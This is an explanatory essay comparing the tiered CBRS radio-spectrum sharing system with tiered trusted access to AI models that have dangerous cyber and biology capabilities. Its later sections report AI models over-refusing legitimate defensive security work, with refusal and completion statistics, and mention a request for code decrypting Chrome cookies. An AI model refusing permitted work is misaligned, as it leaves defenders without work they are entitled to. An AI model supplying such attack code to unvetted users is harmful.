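# CBRS spectrum sharing as a model for tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities

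## Shared radio spectrum, restricted AI models and the argument that links them

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) is a set of US rules under which military radars, paying licensees and the general public share the radio frequencies between 3550 and 3700 megahertz. The rules rank these users in three tiers. Users in a lower tier may transmit only where they will not interfere with the tiers above, and approved databases calculate where each transmitter can operate. Developers of artificial intelligence face a roughly similar problem. Their strongest models can find security flaws in software or assist with biology work. Many people have good uses for those abilities, but a few could do serious harm with them, so in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began giving only some users access to such models or to less restricted versions of them. CBRS is a working example of graded access on a national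 scale, and the question is how much of it would carry over to AI.

### Radio bands and harmful interference

Radio waves differ in frequency, the number of times a wave oscillates each second. A megahertz (MHz) is a million oscillations a second, and a gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. A band is a continuous range of frequencies, and governments allocate each band to certain uses, such as broadcasting or radar. The CBRS frequencies span 150 MHz and are usually called the 3.5 GHz band.

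A receiver picks out a signal by tuning to its frequency. If another transmitter within range uses the same frequency at the same time, the receiver takes in energy from both, and this interference may cause a phone call to drop or a radar to miss a faint echo. Some interference is normal, and regulators mostly concern themselves with the kind they call *harmful*. *Terms and definitions*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), defines harmful interference as interference that endangers a radionavigation or other safety service, or that "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" a radio service that keeps to the rules. The definition comes from the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and does not depend on intent. The ITU's *Radio Interference* notes that the cause may be accidental or deliberate.

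The formal definition of harmful interference uses words like "seriously" that are hard to apply. *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) traces the definition to the late 1940s and notes that critics often call it vague. CBRS avoids some of this vagueness for certain ground-based radars, because its databases cap the total power that all the newcomers' transmitters together may deliver at the radar's antenna. *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2024), by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates non-federal radio use, explains this limit.

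Spectrum also differs from most scarce resources because using it does not deplete it. According to *The Invisible Infrastructure* (Westling, 2026), it is scarce because bandwidth is limited and signals interfere with each other, and also because of how networks are built and whom the law allows to use a frequency. When a radar leaves a frequency idle, the unused capacity cannot be recovered later. If a phone network uses the frequency in the meantime, it is available to the radar again as soon as the network vacates it.

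### The opening of the Navy's band

Regulators long prevented interference by giving one holder the exclusive right to use a frequency in a given area. The growth of mobile data strained that system. In 2010 President Obama called for making 500 MHz of spectrum available for wireless broadband within ten years. The established way to free spectrum was to move federal agencies out of a band and auction it.

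The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers, concluded in *Realizing the Full Potential of Government-Held Spectrum to Spur Economic Growth* (2012) that the government could not keep clearing federal users from spectrum in order to auction it. The panel cited a government estimate that clearing a single 95 MHz band would take ten years and cost about $18 billion. The auctions also brought in little net revenue. The last successful auction to include cleared federal spectrum, in 2006, raised $13.7 billion, but only half of the spectrum was federal and relocating the agencies cost $1.5 billion, which left about $5.35 billion for the federal half.

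PCAST called the apparent shortage of spectrum an illusion created by how the government managed it. It recommended making sharing the norm on federal frequencies, with three tiers of users and a database to keep them apart. It compared the result to a highway that everyone uses but where government traffic can take priority for public safety or national security. It named the 3550–3650 MHz radar band as one of two places to start.

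That band was hard to share near the coast because Navy ships carry powerful radars that use it. In 2010, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages federal agencies' frequencies, had suggested sharing the band if newcomers stayed out of *exclusion zones* around the radars. Large zones could hamper commercial service, as NTIA acknowledged in *Innovation, Collaboration and Sharing in the 3.5 GHz Band* (2015), and its engineers worked with the military and the FCC to shrink them. According to the legal site CommLawBlog, the zones that the FCC adopted in 2015 were 77% smaller than the original ones, but one commissioner still complained that they included several of the country's largest cities. Sensors that detect the radars are therefore appealing, because they let newcomers near the coast give way only when a radar is in use.

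The FCC proposed rules along PCAST's lines in December 2012, which the White House welcomed in *Backing PCAST, Commissioners Propose Spectrum Sharing*. The FCC adopted the rules in April 2015, in *Shared Commercial Operations in the 3550–3650 MHz Band*, and settled the remaining details a year later. It authorized full commercial use on January 27, 2020, seven and a half years after PCAST's report, when it certified CommScope, Federated Wireless, Google and Sony to run the databases (Benton Institute, *FCC Authorizes Full Commercial Deployment In 3.5 GHz Band*).

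The band now has three tiers. Incumbents, chiefly Navy radar but also some satellite ground stations, come first, and everyone else must avoid interfering with them. Holders of a Priority Access License (PAL) come second. Each license is sold at auction and covers a 10 MHz channel in one county, and PAL channels can fill at most 70 MHz of the band. PAL holders are protected from the tier below but not from incumbents. The lowest tier, General Authorized Access (GAA), is open to anyone with a certified device. GAA users need no individual license and may use whatever frequencies the other tiers leave free. *Amendment of the Commission's Rules With Regard to Commercial Operations* (2016), which completed the FCC's rules, gives them no protection from interference, even from one another. A database called a Spectrum Access System (SAS) assigns frequencies to PAL and GAA users.

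### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

An AI model's capabilities are the things it can do when asked. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) focuses on *dangerous* capabilities, those sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. It gives three reasons they are difficult to regulate: they can arise unexpectedly, it is difficult to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and it is difficult to stop its capabilities from spreading to others.

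Many of these capabilities are *dual-use*, meaning that the same ability serves both protection and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw through which an intruder could get in. An engineer who maintains the software could send this request to find flaws to repair, and a thief who has pasted in the same software could send it to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The text of the request doesn't show whose code it is or what the user will do with the answer.

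Biology has faced a similar problem for longer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of laboratories that make DNA to order. Their product helps legitimate research but could in theory help someone build a biological weapon, so they have to screen customers' orders. As DNA synthesis machines have become more common, some researchers have called for hardware locks that would limit what the machines can make.

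AI developers rely on two main safeguards. They train the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as a request to steal credentials, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that flag or block suspicious traffic. Neither safeguard can determine a user's intentions, so stricter settings stop more malicious users but also block more honest engineers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many people who defend computer systems were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* lists authorized penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner has agreed to, among the work that its model Claude may block.

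If a developer can't tell from a request alone whether to fulfill it, information about the person making it might help. Under *trusted access*, the developer therefore checks who a user is and what the work is for, then relaxes the safeguards or provides access to a stronger model.

### From open or closed to graded access

Early arguments about releasing AI models were mostly about whether developers should post a model online for anyone to download and alter, or hold back some or all of it. Shevlane thought that withholding information was a poor way to govern a dual-use technology, because no amount of know-how permits only the good uses. For example, the makers of the chatbot DialoGPT at Microsoft worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate any text unless they found a substitute for the missing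 code online, which gave them full use of the model.

Under Shevlane's alternative, *structured access*, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it without giving them the file. Some controls determine who may use the model, for what purpose and with which capabilities switched on. Others prevent users from copying or modifying the model to escape those limits. The developer can also monitor use, shut out people who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe, all of which is much harder once the file is in circulation. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached over the internet, was an early example. Shevlane also allowed that governments could regulate decisions about access or other parties could take them over from the developer, which leaves room for something like a SAS.

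In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work (Nolan, 2026). It announced wider availability in August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI began a trial of identity-based access in February and expanded its program for defenders in August with two tiers. The more permissive tier offers models trained specially for cybersecurity (*Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*).

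### The case for copying CBRS

For both spectrum and AI models, access was first all-or-nothing and later divided into ranked tiers of users. OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own tiers, whereas federal rules set the CBRS tiers and bind all competing database operators. A similar arrangement for AI could use a hypothetical *AI access coordinator*, which, like a Spectrum Access System (SAS), would grant, check and withdraw permissions, but across AI developers.

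The comparison draws on separate literatures on sharing radio bands and releasing AI models, and no known publication connects them. Writers on radio do treat CBRS as a model, but for other radio bands. ITIF's *Spectrum Sharing* (2022) reports that supporters considered the model ready for wider use, and *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026) treats systems like CBRS as a precedent for "computational authorization", in which software grants permission to transmit as conditions change.

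On the AI side the closest proposal is that of Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Their first tier, for learning, would be open even to anonymous users. The second, for research and development, would require registration and proof of identity as capability rises, and the third would admit only vetted organizations to the most capable systems, with a record of every use. A system receives a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Its overall tier is the highest of these:

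T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

One high score is therefore enough to restrict a system. Toh and Jain's scheme resembles CBRS in that public bodies would run it, but it sorts the models first and then sets conditions for users. CBRS ranks only the users, because they all want the same frequencies.

The argument for carrying the CBRS design over to AI rests on six premises.

1. It is possible to rank users in advance by the strength of their claim. The FCC put naval radar above phone companies before any phone company had switched on a transmitter in the band. For AI, somebody would have to decide before any request arrives whether a hospital's security team outranks a freelance researcher.

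2. Every use passes through a coordinator that can refuse it. Newcomers to the 3.5 GHz band must get their frequencies from a SAS, and their equipment must fall silent or move when the SAS so orders. An AI access coordinator would need the same hold over requests to every developer's models.

3. The system can detect a conflict in time. In CBRS, sensors pick up a radar or the military books its use ahead. In AI the thing to detect is misuse, and early enough to prevent the damage.

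4. Withdrawing permission ends the harm. Interference stops when the transmitter does. A person who loses access to a model keeps whatever the model has already produced.

5. Few can operate outside the system. CBRS devices need FCC certification, and a rogue transmitter puts out a signal that others can trace. AI has *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control.

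6. Some body has the authority to set and enforce the ranks. For radio the FCC and NTIA have it. In the AI programs described above, the company that owns the model decides whom to admit.

The premises depend on one another. Withdrawing access quickly does little good if detection comes late, and even a careful ranking offers little protection if the people it excludes can get an equivalent model elsewhere.

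CBRS broadly meets all six premises. One exception is that Navy ships don't need a database's permission to transmit, so "every use" covers only use by newcomers. In 2024 the FCC described the protected areas around active radars as a success and credited them with growth in commercial use of the band. The FCC was judging its own rules, although it worked out the protections with NTIA and the Defense Department, which operates the radars. The sections below test access to AI models against each premise in turn.

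## How the CBRS band protects its highest-priority users

A base station in the CBRS band may transmit only while a Spectrum Access System (SAS) keeps renewing its permission. If a Navy radar starts up nearby, the SAS has five minutes to shut the station down or move it to another frequency. The SAS usually detects the radar through sensors on the coast. It must also determine which of the thousands of transmitters in the region would interfere with the radar.

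### What each tier may do

Part 96 of the FCC's rules (eCFR, *Citizens Broadband Radio Service*, 2015) splits the band at 3650 MHz. Priority Access License (PAL) holders may operate only below 3650 MHz, where their licenses can fill seven of the ten channels. General Authorized Access (GAA) users may operate across the whole band, including at least 80 MHz that no licensee can claim, although incumbents still have priority.

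| Tier | Frequencies | Protected from | Must accept interference from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Navy radar mostly 3550–3650 MHz; satellite ground stations 3600–3700 MHz | PAL and GAA users | Neither lower tier |
| PAL holders | 3550–3650 MHz | GAA users and other PAL holders | Incumbents |
| GAA users | 3550–3700 MHz, wherever a channel is free | No one | Incumbents, PAL holders and other GAA users |

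Both lower tiers have the same power limits, so a license does not allow a stronger signal. Engineers state these limits in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. Every 10 decibels (dB) multiplies the power by ten, so 30 dBm is one watt. Part 96 caps a phone or other end-user device at 23 dBm, about a fifth of a watt. A low-power base station, called Category A, may use 30 dBm per 10 MHz. A Category B station may use 47 dBm, about 50 watts, but a professional must install it outdoors. These limits apply in the antenna's strongest direction, where the signal may be no stronger than that of a source radiating the stated power equally in all directions.

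A PAL lasts ten years, and one company can hold up to four in a county. The license does not name a frequency. A SAS assigns the channel and can change it temporarily to protect a radar. The license protects only the places that the holder's equipment serves. The SAS draws a boundary around each licensed station where it predicts that the signal will fall to −96 dBm per 10 MHz, and inside that boundary the combined signal of other users on the channel may not exceed −80 dBm per 10 MHz. That limit is about 40 times stronger than the licensee's own signal at the boundary, so second-tier protection is fairly loose there. GAA users may use the channel outside the boundary. If a licensed station goes seven days without contacting the SAS, it loses its protected area until it reconnects.

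Satellite ground stations are simple to protect because they stay in one place. The SAS adds up the signals from every CBRS station on the same frequency within 150 km and keeps the total below −129 dBm per MHz. Radars move and switch on and off, so they need a more elaborate arrangement. CBRS users must also accept any interference from radars, and SAS operators must keep a record that each registrant understands this risk. The risk may be modest for most users, because a CBRS station too weak or distant to disturb a radar is unlikely to suffer from one, according to *CBRS Incumbent Protections and Encumbrances Overview*, an industry guide by Clegg, Gibson and colleagues (2020).

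### One base station, from registration to shutdown

The rules call a base station a Citizens Broadband Radio Service Device (CBSD). Suppose a shipping company wants to put a Category B CBSD on a mast near the naval base in Norfolk, Virginia, to provide wireless links for its cranes. The company has no license, so it will be a GAA user.

The installer first registers the CBSD with a SAS. Under Part 96, the registration includes the station's location, accurate to 50 meters horizontally and 3 meters vertically, and its antenna height, category, serial number and requested tier. For Category B, the SAS also needs the antenna's gain, beamwidth, direction and tilt, which determine how much power the station radiates out to sea. The SAS checks the device's FCC identification number against the FCC's list of certified equipment and must refuse service to any device not on it. Certified devices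 must resist software tampering and may contact only FCC-approved SASs.

Much of this information comes from the installer, and Part 96 requires it to be "true, complete, correct, and made in good faith". If the company registered its antenna as pointing inland when it pointed at the harbor, every later calculation about that station would be wrong. A CBSD must report any change in its registered details within 60 seconds.

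*Spectrum Access System*, Google's guide to its SAS, describes the next steps. The CBSD can make an optional *spectrum inquiry* to ask which channels are available at its location, and the SAS replies with an estimate of the power it could authorize on each one. The CBSD then requests a *grant*, which reserves a channel at a certain power. Before approving the grant, the SAS checks how much interference the new signal would add at protected places. *zkSAS* (2026), a proposal for verifying SAS decisions cryptographically, explains that the standard method processes requests one by one and keeps the running total of interference below each limit.

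The CBSD still can't transmit until it sends a *heartbeat*, a short check-in message, and receives a positive reply. It then repeats the heartbeat for as long as it uses the grant, at an interval that the SAS sets. Google describes these permissions as short-term leases. The CBSD starts every exchange, so the SAS sends an order to stop as a reply to a heartbeat. If the CBSD loses its internet connection, it gets no replies and its permission lapses. The SAS can therefore stop a transmitter it can't reach, which a system that relied on sending out orders couldn't do.

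Now suppose that a ship off Norfolk switches on a radar on the cranes' channel. A sensor detects it and alerts the SAS, which then has 300 seconds to confirm that each CBSD it has selected has either suspended operation or moved to another free frequency. The CBSD itself has 60 seconds to obey an instruction to stop, change frequency or lower its power. The devices on the cranes have 10 seconds to follow the CBSD, and they may transmit only while they receive its authorization signal. If another channel is free, the cranes can move there. Otherwise, they have no CBRS connection until their channel becomes available again.

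SAS operators would use the same system in a national emergency. If the president orders CBRS users off the air under the emergency powers in the Communications Act, the operators must pass on the order as soon as technically possible.

### Finding a radar without tracking the ship

The sensors belong to an *Environmental Sensing Capability* (ESC), a network that a private operator runs with the FCC's approval. They detect radar signals between 3550 and 3650 MHz. Part 96 requires accurate detection by "approved methodologies" but does not specify how weak a signal a sensor must be able to detect. Before using new sensors, an operator must show the FCC that their coverage follows NTIA's guidance.

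Radars in neighboring bands spill energy into the CBRS band, which makes naval radar harder to detect. *Spectrum Sharing at 3.5 GHz*, by Caromi, Hale and colleagues, describes work on this problem at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. A measurement team recorded the band for two months at each of two naval bases, San Diego and Norfolk, to study a shipborne radar called the SPN-43. The recordings produced 14,739 spectrograms, which are images of signal strength across frequency and time. NIST researchers then compared 13 algorithms for detecting the radar in them and found that a small neural network offered the best balance between accuracy and the amount of computation required.

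They used that network to estimate that the radar occupied a channel about 29% of the time. The median busy spell lasted 20 minutes and the median quiet spell 70 minutes, although a few busy spells lasted more than two days. So even next to a naval base, a permanent ban on other users would have left a channel unused most of the time.

The Navy does not want a commercial database to reveal where its ships are, so the SAS uses *Dynamic Protection Areas* (DPAs), which are stretches of coastal water or other places where a radar might operate. When a sensor detects a radar, it activates the whole area on the frequencies in use, and the SAS protects every point in it. Clegg and colleagues explain that each coastal area is large enough to avoid pinpointing a ship but small enough for a reasonable number of sensors to cover. In 2020 there were 105 of these sensor-activated areas. Part 96 forbids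 ESC and SAS operators from keeping or disclosing information about the movements of federal systems beyond what is needed to protect them. The sensors' locations aren't public either.

Sensors are only one way to activate a protection area. At military test and training ranges, the Defense Department reserves frequencies in an online calendar that the SASs check regularly. Part 96 of the FCC's rules generally forbids a SAS to connect to a military system, but the FCC says its staff waived the ban so that SAS operators could use the department's newer automated calendar. The protection areas around eleven ground-based radars are always active.

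### From fixed exclusion zones to sensing

The coastal exclusion zones of 2015 barred CBSDs from the protected frequencies even when no nearby radar was transmitting, as *Spectrum Sharing Dynamic Protection Area Neighborhoods for Radio Astronomy* (2023) points out. Under Part 96, these would become protection zones, where CBSDs may operate with permission, once the FCC had approved at least one sensor network and a SAS was using it. Until then, low-power Category A stations could operate outside the zones, but Category B stations could not operate anywhere.

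In 2018, on NTIA's recommendation, the FCC's staff let Spectrum Access Systems (SASs) replace the coastal zones with Dynamic Protection Areas (DPAs). Some fixed zones remained. In 2020, Clegg and colleagues listed four: the Nevada Test and Training Range and the areas within 80 km of three radar sites in Mississippi, Florida and Maryland.

A failed sensor could look the same as an ocean with no active radar, so the rules require protecting the radar when there is doubt. If sensors do not fully cover a DPA on some frequency, the SAS must treat the area as active on that frequency at all times. A sensor network that can't accurately detect whether a radar is present must also activate the area, as the FCC restated in an April 2026 order, *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver*.

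That order shows how the default can disrupt service. Typhoon Sinlaku was approaching Guam, and Federated Wireless, which runs both a SAS and a sensor network, expected power cuts to disable its sensors there. The protection areas would then have activated automatically and suspended service for about 2,000 CBSDs. Thousands of customers, including schools and oil and gas companies, might have lost their connections during the storm. The FCC allowed the company to treat the areas as inactive for up to two weeks while the sensors were cut off, but required it to activate the areas immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the military told it to.

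The order cites 15 earlier waivers since September 2022 as responses to severe weather. The default seems sensible when a radar might be guiding aircraft, but the repeated waivers suggest it is too strict for hurricanes and typhoons. The waivers were possible because a regulator could act within a couple of days and the military could still reach the operator by other means.

### Adding up the interference

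An active DPA does not silence everyone around it. Each area has a *neighborhood*, the surrounding region whose CBSDs the SAS has to consider. In 2020 the neighborhood for Category B stations could extend more than 450 km from the protection area on the east coast, where the land slopes gently toward the sea. Behind the mountains of the west coast it could be less than 150 km. Within the neighborhood, the SAS predicts how much power each CBSD on the radar's channel would deliver to the radar's antenna and adds up the results:

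I = Σ PᵢGᵢ/Lᵢ

I is the total interference. For each station i, Pᵢ is the transmitter's power, Gᵢ is how much the antennas concentrate that power along the path between the station and the radar, and Lᵢ is the *path loss*, the factor by which the signal weakens on the way. A nearby station has a small Lᵢ, and one whose antenna points away from the sea has a small Gᵢ.

The Defense Department set the interference limit for shipborne radar at −144 dBm per 10 MHz, according to Caromi and colleagues. That is about four billionths of a billionth of a watt. The signal from a full-power Category B station aimed straight at the radar would have to weaken by 191 dB along the way to stay within this limit, even if no other station were using the channel.

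To add up the power from four stations on the same channel, for example, the SAS first has to convert each value from decibels to ordinary units of power, because decibels are logarithms and can't be added directly.

| Station | Signal at the radar (dBm per 10 MHz) | The same in attowatts |
|---|---|---|
| A | −146 | 2.51 |
| B | −147 | 2.00 |
| C | −150 | 1.00 |
| D | −155 | 0.32 |
| Total | −142.3 | 5.82 |
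| Limit | −144 | 3.98 |

Each station would be within the limit by itself, but together they exceed it by almost half. The SAS ranks the stations by contribution and removes them from the channel, largest first, until the rest are together within the limit. The removed stations make up the *move list*. Here the SAS only needs to remove A, which brings the total down to 3.31 attowatts, or about −144.8 dBm, so B, C and D can keep transmitting.

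If A is the shipping company's station, it may not have to leave the channel, because a station on the move list can instead negotiate a lower power with the SAS. In this example, A could stay if it cut its power to about a quarter. The ranking depends on predicted interference, not on who paid for a license, so a PAL holder on a hill overlooking the sea could lose its channel while a GAA user behind a ridge keeps operating.

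The real calculation has to account for changes in path loss over time. In the procedure that NIST helped develop for the launch of CBRS, the SAS drew many random values of path loss for each path and added up the interference for each draw. At every point in the protection area, the total could exceed the limit of −144 dBm in no more than 5% of the draws. Caromi and colleagues show an example for the waters off New York with 80,000 simulated CBSDs and 2,000 draws for each path.

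Two runs of the same program can give slightly different move lists because the program uses random draws. The tests that a SAS had to pass before certification therefore included a margin. To estimate the margin needed, NIST simulated 22,000 CBSDs around a protection area near San Diego and generated 100 move lists. A margin of 1.5 dB, or a factor of about 1.4, was sufficient there.

In most cases, the standard procedure also removes more transmitters than necessary, according to Souryal, Nguyen and LaSorte in *3.5 GHz Federal Incumbent Protection Algorithms*. The four-station example doesn't show this because it covers a single point, where removing the largest contributors first always silences the fewest stations. The extra removals probably arise because a protection area contains many points. A station that interferes at one end of the area may be harmless at the other, so a removal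 list built to satisfy each point separately can be too long. Souryal and colleagues proposed an algorithm that allows more transmissions within the same interference limit.

### Several databases, one total

The shipping company can choose among several competing SAS operators. But the radar receives everybody's signals combined, so an operator that counted only its own customers' signals would underestimate the interference. Part 96 requires the operators to share whatever information they need to coordinate. In practice, all the SASs send each other their registrations, grants and any changes to them every night. A CBSD may register with more than one SAS but can't hold active grants from two at once.

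The operators must also use the same move-list algorithm. Otherwise, each one might leave stations on the air because it expected another to remove them. Even a shared algorithm can produce different lists if it relies on random draws. In *Deterministic Move Lists for Federal Incumbent Protection in the CBRS Band*, Souryal and Nguyen propose lists that do not vary from one run to the next.

A nightly exchange would be far too slow for responding to a radar, so the SAS prepares its move lists in advance. When a sensor detects a radar, the SAS already has a list for that area and channel and only needs to suspend the grants on it. This works because radio interference is predictable. The SAS knows the position and power of every station, so it can calculate what would happen if a ship arrived.

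The drawback is that some of the data may be up to a day old. For instance, a new PAL station may not get full protection from other operators' customers until the next exchange. The exchange also fails occasionally. In *CBRS by the Numbers*, a statistical summary based on the exchanged files, Clegg (2025) attributes gaps in the data to these failures.

### Growth of the band and the 2024 changes

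The most detailed public count of CBRS equipment is NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2024), which uses figures from the SAS operators. There were 400,403 active CBSDs on July 1, 2024, about three times as many as in April 2021. Of these, 71.4% used only GAA grants, and 28.6% had at least one PAL grant. Most of the CBSDs with PAL grants also had GAA grants, so about 95% of all CBSDs relied on GAA, the lowest tier, for at least some of their spectrum. Two-thirds of the CBSDs were in rural areas. CBSDs used at least one of the 15 channels in about 83% of US counties, and all 15 in 41%.

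Growth seems to have slowed sharply since then. Clegg counted 401,257 CBSDs with unexpired grants on March 7, 2025, only 854 more than NTIA had found eight months earlier. In 2023 the number had risen by 78,058. The two counts may use slightly different definitions of an active station, and Clegg's data have gaps, so the exact difference is unreliable, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier pace. Neenan (2026) reports in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* that supporters of the band also fear disruption from higher power limits or an auction.

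NTIA's figures offer some evidence that radar protection has not stopped people from installing CBSDs near the coast. In July 2024, 198,864 CBSDs, almost half the total, were in counties affected by a protection area. These counties gained 46,583 CBSDs in 2023, compared with 31,482 in the rest of the country. But much of the US population lives near the coast, so demand there would be high anyway. The figures can't show how many more CBSDs there would have been with lighter protection, or how often the existing ones had to shut down.

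In 2024, the FCC approved a less cautious way of predicting interference. RCR Wireless News' *CBRS sharing system to be tweaked, enable more uninterrupted spectrum access* reports two main changes. The model now accounts for *clutter*, the buildings and trees that weaken a signal near the ground. It also uses 50% confidence and reliability factors for path loss, a middle estimate. Both changes lower the predicted interference, so fewer CBSDs have to suspend their grants when a radar appears. The effect was largest in Texas, where access expanded for more than 9.2 million people. The Wireless Innovation Forum (2024), an industry body that writes CBRS technical standards, expected the changes to free spectrum in more places and make service in the affected areas reliable enough for critical business uses.

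These changes came after four years of commercial service, and the agencies justified them partly by their "higher confidence through experience". The regulators had started with assumptions that overstated the danger to the radars, then relaxed those assumptions. Tightening loose limits later would have been harder, because companies would already have built networks that relied on the extra access.

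### Where protection falls short

The sensors also need protection, because they have to pick up weak signals from distant ships and a powerful CBSD nearby could drown those out. Clegg and colleagues give the limit on combined interference at the sensor as −109 dBm per MHz, counting all Category A stations within 40 km and all Category B stations within 80 km. This limit can reduce the spectrum available on every PAL channel around a sensor, whether or not a ship is ever there, so a town may in effect lose service because a company chose to put a sensor next to it.

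The FCC does not weigh this burden when it approves a sensor. In 2024 it asked whether it should consider how many people live in the area a new sensor would affect. It also asked whether sensor operators should have to sell their service to every SAS, which they can currently refuse to do. A SAS operator that can't buy access might build its own sensors, which would further limit the stations around them.

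Transmitters in the general tier can interfere with each other and can also suffer interference from the adjacent band. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Secondary Coexistence in a Real-World CBRS Deployment*, Tusha, Dogan-Tusha and colleagues measured a network that a school district in South Bend, Indiana, had built to give students internet access. Its four sites had 18 transmitters in total, far more than the number of separate channels available, so some transmitters had to share. In the summer of 2023, the researchers drove around with phones and a radio scanner and found two sites 1.6 km apart interfering with each other on the same channel. Signal quality improved by 1 to 4 dB when the network changed its frequencies. On the highest channel they tested, powerful 5G transmitters in the adjacent band cut the median download speed by 12 megabits per second.

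Tusha and colleagues conclude that the SAS does not handle interference among GAA users well. They studied only one network, and some of the interference came from the school district's own stations. The result is also consistent with the rules, which do not guarantee GAA users protection from one another. Still, it matters that the tier with the most users gets the least help. The SAS listed all 15 channels as available in South Bend, and the district learned which ones worked well only because researchers measured them.

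The same study compared predicted path loss with measurements. A later version of the standard CBRS model was accurate where the phone had line of sight to the antenna but did poorly where buildings or trees were in the way. The measurements were over a few kilometers in an inland city, so they are weak evidence about signals traveling to a ship. But they show that predictions can be inaccurate, and a SAS compares its limits with predicted totals, without anyone measuring the interference at the radar each time.

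Public reports of CBRS harming a Navy radar are hard to find, and the FCC calls the protection areas a success, but this is limited evidence that the protection works, because the Navy has reasons to keep quiet about any weakness in its radars and a slight loss of sensitivity might go unnoticed. An independent check would require measurements along the coast. NASCTN, a federal network of test laboratories, planned to make them in at least two coastal protection areas to find out whether CBSDs clear the channel in time when a radar appears and whether their combined emissions have raised the background noise. In September 2024, more than four years after commercial service began, *NASCTN CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (McGillivray, Nguyen and Schumann, 2024) still presented only a draft of the test plan.

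## Who would belong in each tier of access to an AI model

Anthropic and OpenAI already sort users into tiers, so premise 1, that users can be ranked in advance, holds in one sense. But their tiers reflect how far each company trusts a user with a dangerous tool, whereas CBRS tiers determine who must give way when two users want the same channel. A CBRS-style ranking is much harder to create for AI because users of a model rarely interfere with each other, and the people most at risk from misuse may never use the model.

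### Tiers for security work

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers with looser safeguards, and security professionals have been able to apply for one since October 2026. All three include Anthropic's most capable models. The table below follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. *Red teaming* means attacking an organization's systems with its permission, to find weaknesses before a real intruder does.

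| Tier | Who may apply | Main work allowed | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software, checking whether suspected flaws are real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration tests and red teaming, developing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

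Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

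OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak, with two tiers above its standard service. Anyone can use the models to review and patch code under the standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue accepts both individuals and organizations and adds work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red covers penetration tests and vulnerability research, and only organizations can apply for it. Users in both tiers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

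A higher tier may loosen safeguards on some models but not others. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for anyone without Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model that OpenAI released in November 2026, requires approval beyond Red, so Daybreak in effect has four levels. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI gives this model the top cybersecurity rating in its own risk framework. Google also let vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon first.

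In August, OpenAI published a test of how much difference the tiers make. It measures the percentage of advanced requests that a model completes, such as requests to link several exploits together or bypass a login. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which required Red access, completed 95.0%. An earlier specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

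Blue access made so little difference because it removes only the separate filters that screen requests. The model's training still leads it to refuse the riskiest requests, so OpenAI trained a different model for Red users. One request in the test was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Of the four setups OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the code.

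OpenAI wrote the test itself, and the score measures how willing a model is to answer rather than how well it answers. The test is also a poor measure of Blue's value for everyday defense, because it contains only advanced requests. The two models were closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because the specialized model's reports were sometimes too short. So a customer who moved from Blue to Red in August mainly gained answers to requests that the general model refused.

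### Biology models and ranking by capability

OpenAI has two tiers of access for biology, both for organizations only. An institution approved under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* can use OpenAI's general models for biological work that fits its mission, but only for the activities in its approved application. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

The second tier is for GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model that OpenAI released for life-science research in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. OpenAI reserves access for organizations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security. OpenAI's *Request access* says the release is limited and some applicants may have to wait. OpenAI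 says everyone else can use a free plugin that connects its coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

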